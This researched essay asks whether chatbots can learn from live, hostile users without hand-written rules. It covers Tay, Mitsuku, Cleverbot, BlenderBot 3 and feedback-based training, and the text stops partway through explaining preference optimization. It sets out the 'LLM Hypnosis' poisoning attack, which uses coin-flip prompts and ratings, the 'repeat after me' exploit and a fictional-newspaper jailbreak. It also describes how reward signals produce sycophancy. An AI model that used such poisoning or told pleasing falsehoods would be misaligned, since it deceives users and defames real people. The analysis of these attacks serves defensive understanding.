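# Will chatbots learn to converse robustly from live, hostile users without hand-written rules?

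## What the question asks and what would count as a yes

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. The forecast is that within a few decades a chatbot will learn to converse by talking with the public, cope with odd inputs, and withstand deliberate attempts to corrupt it, all without hand-written rules.

Chatbot builders once wrote the rules by hand, either from scratch or in AIML, a markup language for matching what a user types to a prepared reply. In *Lifelong Learning Dialogue Systems* (2020), Liu and Mazumder proposed chatbots that would instead keep learning from their users after release, and warned that some users would teach them falsehoods on purpose. Many builders of scripted bots doubted that such a system could last in public, and their standard example became Microsoft's Tay, which Twitter users turned abusive within a day in 2016. Large language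 models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, have since removed part of that doubt, because they can talk about almost anything without anyone scripting their answers line by line. But they learned to do this mostly from data that their developers selected before release. Whether the forecast is nearly true or still wide open depends on what "learn", "rules" and "robustly" mean.

### Weights, before and after release

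A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. A modern model has billions of weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network produces useful output. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a snapshot of the weights therefore captures what the model has learned up to that moment.

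Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). After that, the program uses the weights in every conversation without changing them. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) describes this as by far the most common practice among commercial assistants.

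Developers freeze models for practical reasons. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists the cost of the training machinery, the new safety evaluation that every update requires, and the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier skills when it trains on new material. Later training can also overwrite learned behavior such as refusing dangerous requests, because that behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out.

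Live learning here means any lasting change to a deployed system caused by its conversations with users. A system with a frozen model can still learn in some of these ways, because the system consists of more than the model's weights.

### One false fact, four kinds of learning

People use "learning from users" to mean four different processes. Suppose a user falsely tells a chatbot that the mayor of a large city once went to prison for fraud.

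The bot may go along with a user's false claim for the rest of the conversation. This is in-context learning, in which the text of the conversation affects the replies but the model's weights don't change. A model can learn a new task this way from a few examples, but MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* notes that the knowledge disappears before the next conversation. Other users therefore don't hear the false claim.

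Many products also store notes about the user, called memory, and look them up in later chats. If the claim about the mayor gets into the notes, it can come back next week or next year, but to the same person. OpenAI ties ChatGPT's memories to the individual account, and colleagues in the same business workspace cannot share them. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user who wants to remove a saved item should delete both the item and the chat it came from, since deleting the chat alone may leave the item in place. Notes may also lose information without the user deleting anything. In the tests of *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, a memory that the system repeatedly condensed kept 36.8% of its contents after three rounds, compared with 80.4% for material trained into the weights.

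A stored memory is live learning by the definition above. A private memory teaches the bot nothing about how to talk to anybody else, but a shared one could. *Learning on the Job* tested a frozen model with an external store of short written lessons from past episodes, and found that one model could benefit from lessons another had gathered. If the mayor's prison term had entered a store like that, it would have reached every user the store served, though somebody could still have found the entry and deleted it.

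In batch retraining, the developer collects conversations, selects among them and later uses them to train a new version. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless they opt out, and even then a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can add the whole conversation to the training data, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The falsehood can then reach everyone who uses the new version, and it can persist in later versions built from that one. But it must first be selected, and a single remark about a mayor would probably have little effect among millions of others.

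A determined user can improve those odds. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only an ordinary account. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and give a true sentence on heads and a false one on tails, then rates the answer highly whenever the false one appears. Once the developer trains on the ratings, the model becomes more likely to give any user the false sentence, even in reply to plain questions that don't mention a coin. A few hundred interactions were enough, and general test scores barely changed, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the attack. The models were small, with about seven billion weights, and in the main experiment one training example in ten was poisoned, a larger share than any single user of a large service could supply. But the paper cites evidence that the absolute number of bad examples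 matters more than their share.

With online updating, the weights change during deployment, continuously or at very short intervals, so the story about the mayor could reach strangers the same afternoon. It is hard to say how long the story would stay there, since later updates might overwrite it by accident. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained models on twenty facts one after another and found that a model recites a fresh fact more easily than it uses it, so the bot might repeat the accusation on request but not draw on it elsewhere. The operator cannot delete the story, because the weights don't hold it as a separate entry, and nobody knows how to remove one bad pattern from them reliably. The operator can go back to an earlier copy, but the system then loses everything it has learned since that copy was made.

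The nearest commercial cases come from Cursor, a code editor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Releasing a version and gathering the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports new versions of Composer, Cursor's coding assistant, as often as every five hours, each tested before release. Both systems learn from live users fast enough to count as online updating, but neither is a bot for open conversation.

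A feedback signal is whatever the learner takes as evidence that a reply was good or bad, such as a rating, a correction, thanks or silence. The Cursor work also provides an example. In Jain's simplified version, the model's reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so the model maximizes its reward by showing suggestions only when *p* exceeds 25%. The formula has no term for whether the suggestion is correct. In code that may do little harm, since bad code tends to break. But a chatbot whose users enjoy hearing that the mayor is a crook would be rewarded for telling them so, whether or not it is true. Telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them is called sycophancy.

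### Corruption, manipulation and honest accidents

A hostile user, or "troll" in some studies, is someone who deliberately tries to make the system misbehave or learn something bad. Such users can cause two kinds of harm, and people often argue about chatbots without distinguishing them.

Corruption is a lasting change for the worse in a model, caused by what hostile users feed into live learning. Security researchers call it poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms from the US standards institute NIST, places poisoning at the training stage and separates it from attacks on a model already in use. Manipulation in conversation, often called jailbreaking, belongs to the second group because the attacker gets bad output from the model without changing its weights. A user might ask for a scene from a novel in which the mayor is a convict,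 and then for the front page of the newspaper in that novel. The output may be embarrassing, but the next user gets the same model as before.

Freezing the weights therefore protects them from corruption between versions, but it doesn't protect the model from manipulation. An online learner has to withstand both, and manipulation can lead to corruption. In the coin-flip attack, the user manipulates the model into saying something false and then praises the answer, and the model learns from it.

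In an innocent edge case, the bot fails even though the user means no harm. For example, a user asks about the mayor's convictions, meaning her political beliefs, and the bot invents a criminal record. Or the user has a neighbour with the same name as the mayor who really did go to prison. Vassilev and colleagues exclude accidental failures, which is reasonable for a guide to attacks. The forecast includes them because a bot that repels every troll but slanders the mayor through a misunderstanding does not converse robustly. These cases are also a problem for a bot that learns from live users, because an honest mistake and a planted lie can look exactly alike.

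### Three kinds of hand-written rule

A hand-written rule is an instruction, written by a person, that fixes a chatbot's replies, blocks content or states principles. The strongest kind is the scripted reply, where a person writes the exact words. For example, if a message contains the mayor's name and the word "prison", the bot answers that it does not discuss court cases. A filter only blocks content, and might discard any output that links a living politician to a crime or keep conversations on that theme out of the training data. A written principle states in general terms how the model should behave, for instance that it should not accuse a real person without a reliable source, and leaves the model to apply it. Developers can build principles into training, as some do with written constitutions, or put them in a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages.

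People also write the learning procedure, so if that counted as a hand-written rule, the forecast would be false by definition. Liu and Mazumder suggest, for example, that a chatbot hold each new fact in a buffer until *K* other randomly chosen users have confirmed it. This check does not count as a hand-written rule here because it governs how the system learns, not what it may say. The choice of a feedback signal does not count either, although it can shape behaviour as much as any principle.

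### Three readings of the forecast

With these distinctions the forecast splits into three versions.

- The strict reading: an open-domain public system, one that talks with anyone about anything, updates itself from its conversations. It has no scripted replies, filters or written principles, no human approves its updates, and it withstands coordinated attack.
- The middle reading: the system has no scripted replies and really does learn from its users, but people may select the data, add filters, write principles and approve each version.
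- The loose reading: a learned model, whatever data it learned from, converses robustly with hostile users.

Any system that satisfies the strict reading also satisfies the middle one, and any system that satisfies the middle one also satisfies the loose one. A forecaster's probabilities should therefore follow P(strict) ≤ P(middle) ≤ P(loose). If one person gives the forecast 90% and another gives it 5%, they may just have different readings in mind.

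In the middle reading, "really does learn" is vague enough that almost any company could add a little user data to a finished model and claim a yes. A fair test is whether the version trained on users' conversations does measurably better than the version without them. Jackson and colleagues made this comparison for Composer and found that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, a modest but real gain. In open conversation, the best-known attempt is BlenderBot 3, which Meta released publicly in 2022 partly to collect such data.

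### What "robustly" could mean

Vassilev and colleagues use "robustness" to mean a system's ability to withstand attacks. They assess it by risk, meaning how far an attack threatens the system and how bad the outcome would be. They don't specify an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on how the system is used. A forecast needs a specific standard, and at least three are in use.

One standard is that the system never fails. According to theoretical work reported by Vassilev and colleagues, if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, there is a prompt that will trigger it, even if nobody ever finds that prompt. By this standard the answer is very probably no on all three readings, and it would be no for humans too.

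Another possible standard is that the system fails no more often than a trained person in the same job. One could test this by giving experienced support staff and the model the same hostile conversations. Even at equal failure rates, the model could do more harm, because every copy has the same weak spot. An attacker who finds a phrase that works can use it on all of them, while a tired employee's lapse doesn't make other employees fail the same way.

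The last standard is that the system fails rarely enough to stay in service. It is the least demanding of the three and the easiest to observe. Tay failed it, since Microsoft withdrew the chatbot in less than 24 hours. What counts as rare depends on volume. Cursor's suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day, and a chatbot with that traffic that failed once in a million requests would fail 400 times a day. An operator could perhaps tolerate 400 rude answers but would find 400 invented prison terms much harder to defend. Testing before release cannot prevent every failure, but Vassilev and colleagues argue that it can make a successful attack take more effort than most attackers will put in. The standard's weakness is that an operator may keep a bad system running because nobody has noticed the damage, and the coin-flip experiments show that this could happen.

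Staying in service is the most useful of these standards for forecasting, and the loose and strict readings give very different answers under it. Commercial chatbots meet hostile users every day and remain on the market, so on the loose reading the answer is already close to yes. The standard is much harder to meet on the strict reading, because a failure does not change a frozen model, but a system that updates itself can learn to repeat the failure and fail more often the next day. Such a system would have to keep its failures rare and also keep them from accumulating, with nobody checking the updates.

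## The case for writing the replies by hand

A scripted chatbot cannot accumulate failures this way, because nothing one user types changes what it says to the next, but somebody has to write everything it says. Steve Worswick has written the replies for Mitsuku, a chatbot now called Kuki, since 2005. According to VentureBeat's *Mitsuku chatbot wins most humanlike A.I. Loebner Prize again*, he was a music producer who put a talking teddy bear on his website and found it drew more attention than his music.

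### One pattern, one reply

Mitsuku runs mainly on AIML rules. *Suzette, the Most Human Computer* (Wilcox and Wilcox, 2011) gives a simplified example in which the pattern `DO YOU LIKE *` triggers the reply "I love it." The asterisk matches one or more words, so the rule works well for "Do you like pie?" but badly for "Do you like being insulted?" An author can add a second rule that takes priority when the topic is food. Rules can also check the bot's own previous line. If the bot has just asked about ice cream and the user types "chocolate", the reply can be about chocolate ice cream rather than candy.

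The program can save whatever the wildcard matched. Travis Nelson of Pandorabots, the company behind Mitsuku, gave Link the example "I like tea" (*How Human Can You Make a Chatbot?*, 2020). The program treats "I like" as the fixed part and "tea" as the wildcard, then stores "tea" so it can answer if the user later asks what they like.

ICONIQ's *About Kuki's Design and Technical Implementation* explains that Kuki learns details locally, within a conversation, but learns nothing globally without a human supervisor's approval. If someone tells Kuki that the mayor went to prison, it may save the remark for that person, but it will repeat it to other users only if somebody at the company approves. Kuki matches words and cannot check court records, so someone who can check them has to decide.

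ICONIQ, a subsidiary of Pandorabots, also advertises Kuki as impervious to toxicity and corruption. The company is promoting its own product, but the claim about corruption is easy to believe, because users' text never enters the shared rules and so can't corrupt them. Kuki has also had plenty of exposure, having exchanged over a billion messages with an estimated 25 million people.

Mitsuku also did well in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Alan Turing's test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. It won in 2013 and every year from 2016 to 2019. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) announced the fifth win. In the 2016 final, where 1 was the best possible score, Mitsuku got 1.25 and the runner-up got 2.25.

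Mitsuku's five wins show only that it was the best of the entrants. Wilcox (2014) complains in *Winning the Loebner's* that the qualifying round long consisted of questions such as what one uses a hammer for, with no conversation. The contest also barred entrants from connecting to the internet, which excluded any system that depended on it.

### What people type to a chatbot

Experience Magazine, citing Worswick, reports that abuse, swearing and sex talk appear in around 30% of what users type to Mitsuku. Worswick also wrote an essay about the problem, "The curse of the chatbot users". *Let's Change the Subject* (2019) searched 600,000 conversations with American customers for abusive keywords and found abuse in about 5% of the material. It also cites an earlier study that found 11%. The rate depends on both the method of counting and the bot, because a keyword search misses abuse in polite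 words and a famous chatbot probably attracts people who want to provoke it. Even at 5%, a bot that receives 20,000 messages a day gets 1,000 abusive ones.

Most of these people are probably not hostile users in the sense used here, since someone who swears at a bot out of boredom isn't trying to teach it anything. But a bot that learns by copying would learn to swear from them either way.

Worswick tried several ways of dealing with abusive users. At first Mitsuku stayed patient, and users bullied it more. Then he gave offenders five warnings, with a siren, and banned them for a few days. This worked, but visits and advertising revenue fell. Finally he wrote insulting replies. When a user calls Mitsuku ugly, it answers, "Your face would make an onion cry." Abusers became friendlier, and people began sharing the replies on internet forums.

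Bruce and Sue Wilcox had similar trouble with their own scripted bot, Suzette. They programmed it to warn abusive users, eventually hang up on them, and recognize their internet address if they came back under another name. Some users then apologized, thinking they had offended a real person.

An author can do this kind of work because he controls the replies. He reads the logs and writes a better line, and every user gets it the next day. The logs themselves would have been poor training data. Worswick said that a chatlog with the same swearword repeated twenty times was no use to him, and a program would probably have learned only to swear from it.

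### Bots that reuse what people say

Some chatbots learned from the public long before Tay. Jabberwacky and its successor Cleverbot store what people type and reuse it when it seems to fit. Either bot might ask one user how her weekend was, save her answer, and give the same answer when someone else asks about its weekend. According to Wilcox and Wilcox, Cleverbot had 45 million lines of this material by 2011.

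They say a bot like Cleverbot picks up new material without further programming, but its replies are a contradictory mixture of what many strangers have said. It has no stable personality, and nobody can fit it to a particular job, such as playing a character in a game. A scripted bot can have a smooth and consistent personality, but its writers have to write everything it says, and people chat about a great many things.

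The Wilcoxes first planned to imitate the absent users of a virtual world by storing what each had said and filling the gaps with sentences from Google results. They switched to hand-written rules after Google began blocking their queries.

By 2014 Cleverbot had collected 50 million lines of chat, but Bruce Wilcox thought it had no algorithm good enough to find the right one in "that sludge pile". Cleverbot had not qualified for the Loebner Prize since 2010, even though the 2013 questions suited it better than any before. His own two winning bots had about 16,000 rules each. Wilcox sells scripting services, so he isn't neutral, but he was right that more recorded chat did not by itself make a better bot.

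John Barnden, an AI researcher and Loebner judge, thought there was enough evidence for the statistical approach to make it worth trying. But he expected a general chatbot to need a much broader range of data than call-center recordings (*How to Be Human*, MIT Technology Review, 2006).

A bot that reuses its users' lines will also reuse the hostile ones. A developer called "bitshepard" told the forum Hacker News about a chatbot that became racist a day or two after going live. The developer traced the change through the logs to one particularly vitriolic user, then left the bot running to see whether it would recover. After a few months of other conversations, it made racist remarks less often but had not stopped. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog by the doctoral student Russell Thomas, quotes the story. Nobody has verified it, but as described it is a clear case of a user corrupting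 a bot, and arguably a better example for the sceptics than the one they usually give.

### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on March 23, 2016, with the persona of a young American woman who used slang and emojis. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) traces its technology to Xiaoice, a popular Microsoft chatbot in China. Both systems stored past conversations, searched them for situations like the current one, and ranked the possible answers. Improvisational comedians supplied some of Tay's training material. Tay could tell jokes, play games and comment on people's selfies.

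Microsoft expected Tay to improve by talking with the public. "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets," the researcher Kati London said before the launch, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. The company had prepared for some abuse. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, later wrote that the team had built many filters, studied a range of users and stress-tested the bot before opening it to a wider group.

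Thomas reconstructed the first day from public posts. At 11:00 a thread about Tay appeared on /pol/, a board on the website 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. For nearly six hours they taunted the bot more or less at random, which got laughs but didn't transform it. At about 16:50 one user discovered that Tay would obey the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later another posted instructions.

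Tay went on to praise Hitler and insult the game designer Zoe Quinn. Microsoft took it offline after sixteen hours. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) recounts that the company accidentally switched it back on about a week later while working on the program, and soon had to shut it down again. By then Tay had produced about 93,000 tweets.

Microsoft gave two explanations that don't quite match. Its first statement, which Snopes reprints, called Tay a machine learning project and said its bad responses reflected how some people were talking to it "as it learns". Two days after the launch, Lee blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability. The first explanation suggests corruption, while the second could just as well describe manipulation in conversation.

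According to BuzzFeed News, users corrupted Tay by feeding it hateful language until it learned to produce such language unprompted. The security writer Davi Ottenheimer disagreed in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). He went through tens of thousands of tweets and concluded that the offensive ones were almost always dictated. A user would tell Tay to repeat something, then publish a screenshot showing only Tay's reply.

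Thomas first wrote publicly that the dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system, so Tay could reuse them with other people. He retracted this later the same day because he could find no case of Tay doing so.

Users did not dictate all of Tay's bad tweets. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Thomas thought the program seemed to be joining fragments from a large body of text, and doing it badly. If so, Tay could have produced the sentence without any trolls. The computer scientist Kristian Hammond objected to the word "learning". In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot* (2016), he described Tay as a system that recorded, sliced and reassembled strings of words without understanding them.

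Hammond's complaint is partly about vocabulary. If users' words stayed in the system and changed later replies, that counts as live learning here, however stupid the process was. It is harder to establish whether this happened to any important degree. Thomas had no access to Tay's code, and sixteen hours is a short time to look for lasting effects. But the evidence outsiders collected points mostly to manipulation, so Tay is weaker evidence against learning from the public than its fame suggests.

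The "repeat after me" function may not have been learned either. Following a tip from a reader, Thomas found rules for "repeat after me" and "repeat this" in a public collection of AIML written for ALICE, an older scripted chatbot. His post *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) reports that when he tried them on a live copy of ALICE, the first command produced only dots, but the second made the bot echo whatever followed. He inferred that Microsoft had used ALICE's rules, or a similar set, and had forgotten to remove this one. His test shows that scripted bots had such rules, but it doesn't show that Tay did. Still, such a blunt command looks much more like something a programmer wrote than something a bot picked up from chatting.

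If Thomas is right, Tay, the standard example of a learning bot gone wrong, failed largely because of a hand-written rule. Scripts are also not entirely safe, because when a reply contains a wildcard, the author writes only part of it and the user writes the rest. This hardly matters in a private chat, where only the user sees their own words repeated, but Tay repeated people's words in public, under Microsoft's name.

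Filters also had gaps. Thomas found that Tay had a rule for deflecting questions about Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming. Tay still insulted Quinn, one of the campaign's targets.

Xiaoice had 20 million registered users in 2016, and Neff and Nagy describe its code as functionally similar to Tay's, yet it caused no comparable scandal. They point out that Chinese social networks were less public. A troll who gets a bot to praise Hitler in a private chat has no audience, so most of the fun is gone. Microsoft's next English-language bot, Zo, steered away from politics and religion. The contrast between Tay and Xiaoice supports the sceptics in one respect, since it suggests that the same program can behave well or badly depending on who talks to it. But it also means that an operator can lower the risk by choosing where the bot talks, without writing any replies by hand.

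### The argument in premises

Put as strongly as possible, the case for scripts runs as follows.

1. Any large public includes hostile users.
2. A chatbot that learns from its users copies what they teach it.
3. It cannot judge which of them to trust.
4. Hostile users will therefore get their words into its replies, and only replies that a responsible person has written are safe.

The first premise is secure. Every count of abuse supports it, and nothing suggests that people will stop.

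The second is true of Cleverbot but not of every learner. Cursor's suggestion model learns from whether programmers accept its edits, and it doesn't have to repeat anything they type. This makes an attack harder but not impossible, since the attackers in the coin-flip experiments planted a false sentence using only ratings.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which was a fair description of the chatbots of 2016. They did not understand what anyone said to them. Hammond thought the fix might be fairly modest, because a bot would only need to understand enough to notice when someone was playing with it. Researchers have since tested whether a learner can filter out trolls. The third premise could stop being true as software changes, while the first is about people and will probably always hold.

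Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that people must write the replies by hand. A person can approve a reply without writing it, as Kuki's makers accept when they let a supervisor approve what the bot has learned. Hand-written rules can also be unsafe, and "repeat after me" was probably one of them.

### Where the scripts run out

The main objection to hand-written replies is that nobody can write enough of them. AIML makes the problem worse because its patterns are so simple. By Wilcox and Wilcox's count, AIML needs four rules to catch "I love you" wherever it appears in a sentence, and twelve if other words can come between those three. The twelve rules still wrongly match "What I hate most is the way people love you." The Wilcoxes designed a rival language, ChatScript, that needs only one rule for all this. A better language lets each rule cover more phrasings, but people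 still say just as many different things.

Conversations also branch. Nelson observed that many begin alike and then diverge greatly. If people have ten plausible answers to each thing a bot says, which is a low estimate, there are 10ⁿ possible conversations after *n* exchanges, or 100,000 after five and a million after six. Mitsuku, one of the largest scripted bots, had about 220,000 rules in 2014, fewer than the number of possible six-exchange conversations.

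Bot writers avoid scripting every branch of a conversation by having the bot respond only to the latest message. Richard Wallace, who created AIML and ALICE, held that in most casual chat each reply depends only on the last thing said. This works for a greeting, but it fails when someone in a conversation about ice cream answers "Strawberry", which makes no sense without the question before it.

Keeping track of the topic is possible in AIML but so awkward that authors mostly avoided it. In 2005 ALICE had 41,000 rules, and only 55 of them belonged to topics. A user who mentioned being an accountant would get a series of questions about accounting whatever he answered, and the Wilcoxes could find no way to stop them.

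Bruce Wilcox admits that answering every question meaningfully is "an impossible task", and his bots quibble and stall when they have no good rule. This is only sometimes harmless. Pandorabots once worked on a shopping bot for a retailer, and Nelson told Link that customers began confiding in it about their bodies, an innocent edge case that its developers had not foreseen. Apologizing and then offering them jeans would have been a terrible answer. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* argues more generally that conversation is too unruly and too dependent on context for explicit rules, and that machine learning had made significant advances where rules had not.

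The advantage soon showed up in direct comparisons. In 2020 Google researchers introduced Meena, a neural network with 2.6 billion weights trained on filtered conversations from public social media. They scored each chatbot by averaging the percentage of its replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific to the conversation. "I don't know" usually makes sense but is rarely specific, so a bot cannot score well by stalling. The full version of Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people and about 56% for the best existing chatbot in the comparison. ICONIQ lists the Meena paper among the research that features Kuki.

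Pandorabots was not persuaded. Nelson told Link that Meena and Blender, a similar system from Facebook, cost too much to build as business tools and had no consistent personality. Either might give two very different answers to the same question. Link also mentions a report that Blender made up facts. These were good objections in 2020, and a scripted bot makes up facts only if its author writes them in. But the objections are reasons not to use such a model for a shop or a bank, and they do little to support the claim that scripts are better for open conversation.

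Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a test closer to Turing's own in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Participants chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, and ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

GPT-4.5 had written instructions to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang, a character fairly similar to Tay's. Without the persona, its score fell to 36%. Such instructions are closer to a written principle than to a scripted reply, so only the strict reading would rule them out.

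These results refute the claim that a chatbot needs hand-written replies to talk well about anything. They also refute the second premise as a general statement about learning, since a model can learn how people talk from an enormous amount of text without repeating what the last rude user said to it. Barnden's guess about broader data held up better than Wilcox's contempt for the sludge pile, though it took a much better algorithm as well as more text.

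The objection to learning from live users still stands, because neither the Meena study nor the GPT-4.5 study tested a system that updates itself from its users. Google's researchers filtered the conversations before they trained Meena on them, and the full version of Meena also filtered its output. The people who questioned GPT-4.5 were volunteers in an experiment, and their conversations did not change its weights.

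## The case for learning from users

Supporters of live learning think it is wasteful not to train a chatbot on its conversations with users. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* that a chatbot has most of its conversations after its developers finish training it. If its weights are frozen by then, it misses most of what people could teach it.

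### Why learn from the public

Developers usually pay people to write sample conversations or rate replies. Shuster, Xu and colleagues argue in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that this doesn't scale, and that paid workers may not talk about what interests real users. Liu and Mazumder add that no collection of training data, however large, covers all the ways people can say something. Critics of scripted bots had made the same complaint about hand-written replies.

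The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the historical argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers kept building human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. In chatbots too, neural networks that learned from huge amounts of text have outperformed hand-written rules.

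But Sutton's lesson is about methods, and GPT-4.5 used a general learning method even though its weights were frozen when people talked to it. The essay is therefore much stronger evidence against scripted replies than for live learning. A later proposal by David Silver and Sutton supports the optimists more directly. It describes an "era of experience" in which AI systems would improve by continually learning from their own interactions with the world. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to conversation in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They argue that good human-written data is running out and that imitation cannot take a system beyond what people already know. Since these systems exist to help people, talking with users is an obvious source of experience.

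The comparison with games is imperfect, though, because the rules of chess determine who won, whereas a chatbot learns whether it did well from the user, who may be mistaken or lying.

### Learning by copying people

Hancock and colleagues built a "self-feeding" chatbot, which gathers its own training examples as it talks. It starts with ordinary conversations between people, plus 1,000 rated examples from which it learns to estimate how satisfied the user is. If the estimate is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bot saves the user's latest message as an example of what to say in that situation. If it is below 0.5, the bot asks, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" It saves the answer and learns to predict such answers as a separate task. The developers periodically retrain the bot on everything it has collected.

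In a test of picking the right reply from 20 candidates, a bot trained on 20,000 human examples got 30.3% right. Adding 60,000 saved messages and 60,000 corrections raised this to 39.7%. When the bot started with 131,000 human examples, the same additions raised its accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%.

About 20,000 corrections helped as much as 60,000 saved messages, although nearly half of the corrections, such as "tell me what your favorite breakfast food is", would have made no sense as replies. Each correction addressed something the bot had just got wrong, while the saved messages came from conversations that were already going well.

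The bot also had to learn from the human side of the conversation. When the researchers added the bot's own replies to the training data, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 19.3%. When they added only the replies that seemed to have pleased people, it still fell to 22.7%.

All these users were paid crowdworkers told to chat naturally. Hancock and colleagues left the workers' typing errors and misunderstandings in the data, which makes the result more realistic, but such mistakes are different from deliberate trolling.

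Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020), in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, trained a bot to copy members of the public. They released LIGHT, a free online game in which a player and a bot act out characters in a medieval fantasy world. The first model learned from crowdworkers' dialogues. The researchers then repeatedly added players' lines to the training data and released a new model. By the time they froze the data, 13,188 people had played. Over three rounds, accuracy at picking a player's actual next line from 20 candidates rose from 81.6% to 87.6%.

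The researchers paid only for advertising, and each line from a player cost about a fifth as much as one from a crowdworker. The players' lines were also more useful, and reaching the same accuracy with crowdworkers' lines cost over eight times as much. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers did and "hug" 3.7 times as often, while crowdworkers talked more about farms and harvests. These differences support the claim that paid workers don't talk like real users.

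Real players also revealed a problem that did not show up in the accuracy scores. A larger model made fewer mistakes, but fewer people went on to another episode after talking to it, apparently because it was more boring. Learning from players raised the share who continued by only 1.3 ± 0.7 percentage points, while giving them more choice about how to continue raised it by 3.3.

LIGHT was a relatively safe place for a bot to learn. The bot could only choose lines from a list that the researchers had checked for offensive language, so the worst a troll could teach it was to use a harmless line at the wrong moment. Some threats are also acceptable in a fantasy game, because a thief who threatens to steal your money is in character.

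### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

A chatbot can learn by copying its users when both sides do the same sort of thing, as they do in small talk or a game. But an assistant that copied people asking for restaurants would learn to ask for restaurants rather than find them. It needs feedback on whether its own replies were good.

In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. The largest version had 175 billion weights, could search the internet and stored notes about what users told it. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons, such as "off topic" or "rude". According to a footnote in Meta's report, training happens in successive large batches and the model does not update online, although the report's title describes an agent that "continually" learns.

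BlenderBot 3 also had many hand-written rules. If a keyword list or a trained classifier flagged a message from the user or the bot, the bot changed the subject. It gave scripted replies on self-harm and medical topics such as covid. Strictly speaking, those replies rule out BlenderBot 3 even on the middle reading, although Meta could have let the model write them.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes what Meta did with over 353,000 of the resulting conversations. By the researchers' rough count, made with a classifier, about 30% of users tried to provoke the bot or sent it toxic messages. In those conversations, 2.4% of the bot's replies were inappropriate, compared with 0.6% in ordinary ones.

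The researchers paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the messages. They combined these judgments with users' feedback to train a reward model, a second network that scores replies. Then they retrained the bot to produce more replies like the high-scoring ones and fewer like the low-scoring ones. The new version, BlenderBot 3x, gave good replies 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%, and its replies in difficult conversations were safer.

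This is probably the best evidence for the optimists. A bot talked with the public, including trolls, and its developers used the conversations to make it better and safer. The result meets the test proposed earlier for the middle reading, that training on users' conversations should measurably improve the bot. But the developers still used paid workers as intermediaries between the public and the model.

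The workers were also needed to check users' flags. They judged 46% of the replies flagged as inappropriate to be good, and 53% of those flagged as nonsensical. Some users had perhaps clicked for fun, and others may have had different standards. Meta's researchers expected the problem to continue, so they also built SafetyMix, a benchmark for methods of detecting trolls.

### Learning from complaints

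People rarely use rating buttons. BlenderBot 3's users, for example, rated fewer than 5% of its messages. People are much more likely to complain in words or ask again. Jin and colleagues examined WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations between the public and ChatGPT, and found that 26.5% of users' messages repeated a request with some kind of feedback, such as "Could you provide more details?" Only 1.25% expressed praise.

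Their method turns these complaints into training data in four steps.

1. A language model finds messages in which a user asks again and gives feedback.
2. The model being trained rewrites its earlier answer to take account of the feedback. It also gets a short summary of the user's preferences, drawn from past conversations.
3. A reward model discards any rewrite that scores lower than the original, and further filters remove other poor examples.
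4. Training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely.

The last step uses direct preference optimization. For each answer, it compares the probability that the new model produces it with the probability that a frozen copy of the old model does, and takes the log of their ratio. This log ratio is Δ⁺ for the rewrite and Δ⁻ for the original, and training maximizes log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)). The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the model responds to the difference.

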